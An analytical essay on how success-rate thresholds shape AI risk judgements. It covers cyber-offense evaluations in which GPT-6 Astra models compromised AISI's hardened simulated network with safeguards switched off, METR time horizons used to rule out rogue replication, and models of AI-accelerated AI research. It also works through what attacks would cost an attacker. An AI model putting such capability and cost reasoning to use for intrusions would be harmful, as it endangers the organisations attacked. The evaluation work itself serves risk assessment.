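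Some outside evaluators report averages on some tests and best-of-several results on others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
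| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

At a 20% threshold, Astra gained three of the five rows, and at 50% it gained two. At 80%, the two models had the same results. On a third set of narrower challenges, Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. That count is relevant to an attacker who can retry, but it doesn't show whether Astra solves those challenges every time or one time in ten.

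METR based its 2025 risk assessment on time horizons. It extended the trend for OpenAI's models and, using a pessimistic estimate (the 97.5th percentile), projected a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered any horizon below 20 hours too short for catastrophic risk from rogue replication or automated AI research. It also expected the 80% horizon to be about four times shorter, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

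Models soon improved too much for this argument to hold. In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, close to METR's pessimistic projection for OpenAI in April. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person a working week, about twice the 20-hour level. Their 50% horizons are no longer short enough to be evidence that they are safe, though this doesn't prove that they are dangerous, because METR never said that 20 hours would be enough.

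METR also estimated the 50% horizon of a hypothetical composite agent that performed as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested on it. This horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warned that the 10-hour figure is too high for a single agent, because METR selected the luckiest results after the tests. An attacker who can recognise success and has several models to choose from could come closer to that figure than an ordinary user.

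### From never to always

The choice of threshold made almost no difference in one important test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that, in every completed run, both Astra models compromised the institute's hardest simulated network so far without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

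AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network that represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier networks, it had strong security controls and no weakness planted for a model to find. AISI told the models to take control of the systems in the research part of the network but didn't tell them how. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to withstand attacks for much longer.

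*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways the conditions still favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, as well as some Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked the latest updates. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to intrusions. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most organisations' networks. But AISI noted that better software around the models, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved their results.

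GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows with 95% confidence that its success rate under these conditions was above 78%. Twelve runs are slightly too few to establish that it meets an 80% threshold, and far too few for 99%. But GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold whether it is set at 10%, 50% or 75%, since GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished.

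Nobody would expect such a jump from METR's fitted curves. On GPT-5's curve, the 50% horizon would have to grow about 1,400-fold for success at a given task length to rise from 5% to 95%. With a doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about three years. The curve is this flat partly because it averages over easy and hard tasks. On a single task, success can rise much faster once a model gains the abilities it lacked, but it doesn't always, as the 3 and 6 successes in ten on The Last Ones show.

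Once a model succeeds every time, further progress can still be measured by how long its runs take and how much they cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At $168 per attempt, even a model that succeeded only 5% of the time would cost an attacker less than $3,400 per success on average.

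The result is weaker evidence about networks with active defenders, because the models faced none. A security team would have time to notice a 15-hour attack, so the models' success rate against defenders could be much lower, and nobody can estimate it from these runs.

AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI has also suggested such abilities increasingly come from general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, the reliability that developers build for ordinary customers also helps attackers.

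### Automating AI research

AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement, perhaps faster than people can manage the risks. They can do much of this research with a low success rate, because an agent can propose a change to a training program, test it, and discard it if it doesn't help. If one idea in 100 works and each test costs $100, a working idea costs $10,000. METR's 50% horizon may therefore be too strict a measure for this work. In one of Anthropic's recurring tests, each new model tries to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026.

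Failures are cheap only when experiments are small. If one idea in 100 works and testing each idea takes a $1 million training run, finding a working idea costs $100 million on average. The tests also have to be accurate. If a test passes every good idea but also 2% of the bad ones, about two thirds of the ideas that pass are bad.

Developers tend to judge this risk by how much AI speeds up research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its task-based tests. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google also considered how much AI speeds up research as a whole.

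Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. It passed a 50% threshold during those months but did not reach 80%. Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

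How reliable the AI has to be depends on how large a speed-up would be dangerous. METR's 2025 assessment used a tenfold speed-up, and argued that this would require almost full automation of engineering with little oversight, because in some areas reviewing and correcting AI code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. A simple model makes the point. If a person reviews every task in a fraction v of the usual time and redoes the ones the AI gets wrong, then

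speed-up = 1 / (v + 1 − p)

where p is the AI's success rate. With v = 10%, the AI needs a 60% success rate to double the speed of the work and 90% to make it five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires an AI that never fails. If reviews take only 2% of the usual time, 92% is enough.

METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking this middle ground, in which AI greatly accelerates research but does not yet fully automate it. METR also thought the report's survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

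By autumn, METR had examined Anthropic's research from the inside. In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) interprets METR's findings to mean that AI had roughly doubled the speed of progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the simple model, an AI that fails 40% of the time could double the speed of progress.

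Poor judgement may hold AI research back more than unreliability does. In METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Retries can't fix a success rate close to zero, and a model that can't recognise a good design can't choose the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to judgement, because it may take a long time to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. It is uncertain how far the rapid growth in time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues found carries over to such work.

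This objection works better against full automation than against a large speed-up, because people can supply the judgement while agents do the rest. If choosing directions and assessing results take 10% of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, the same staff can do research ten times as fast, or about three times as fast if those tasks take 30%.

Computing power could impose a lower limit. Davidson argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would cancel the benefit of extra AI labour, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. A shortage would also make judgement more valuable. If a company has enough computing power for ten large training runs a year, and one in 100 of the ideas it picks works, it has about a 10% chance of finding a working idea that year. If better judgement raised the share of good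 ideas to one in five, the chance would be 89%.
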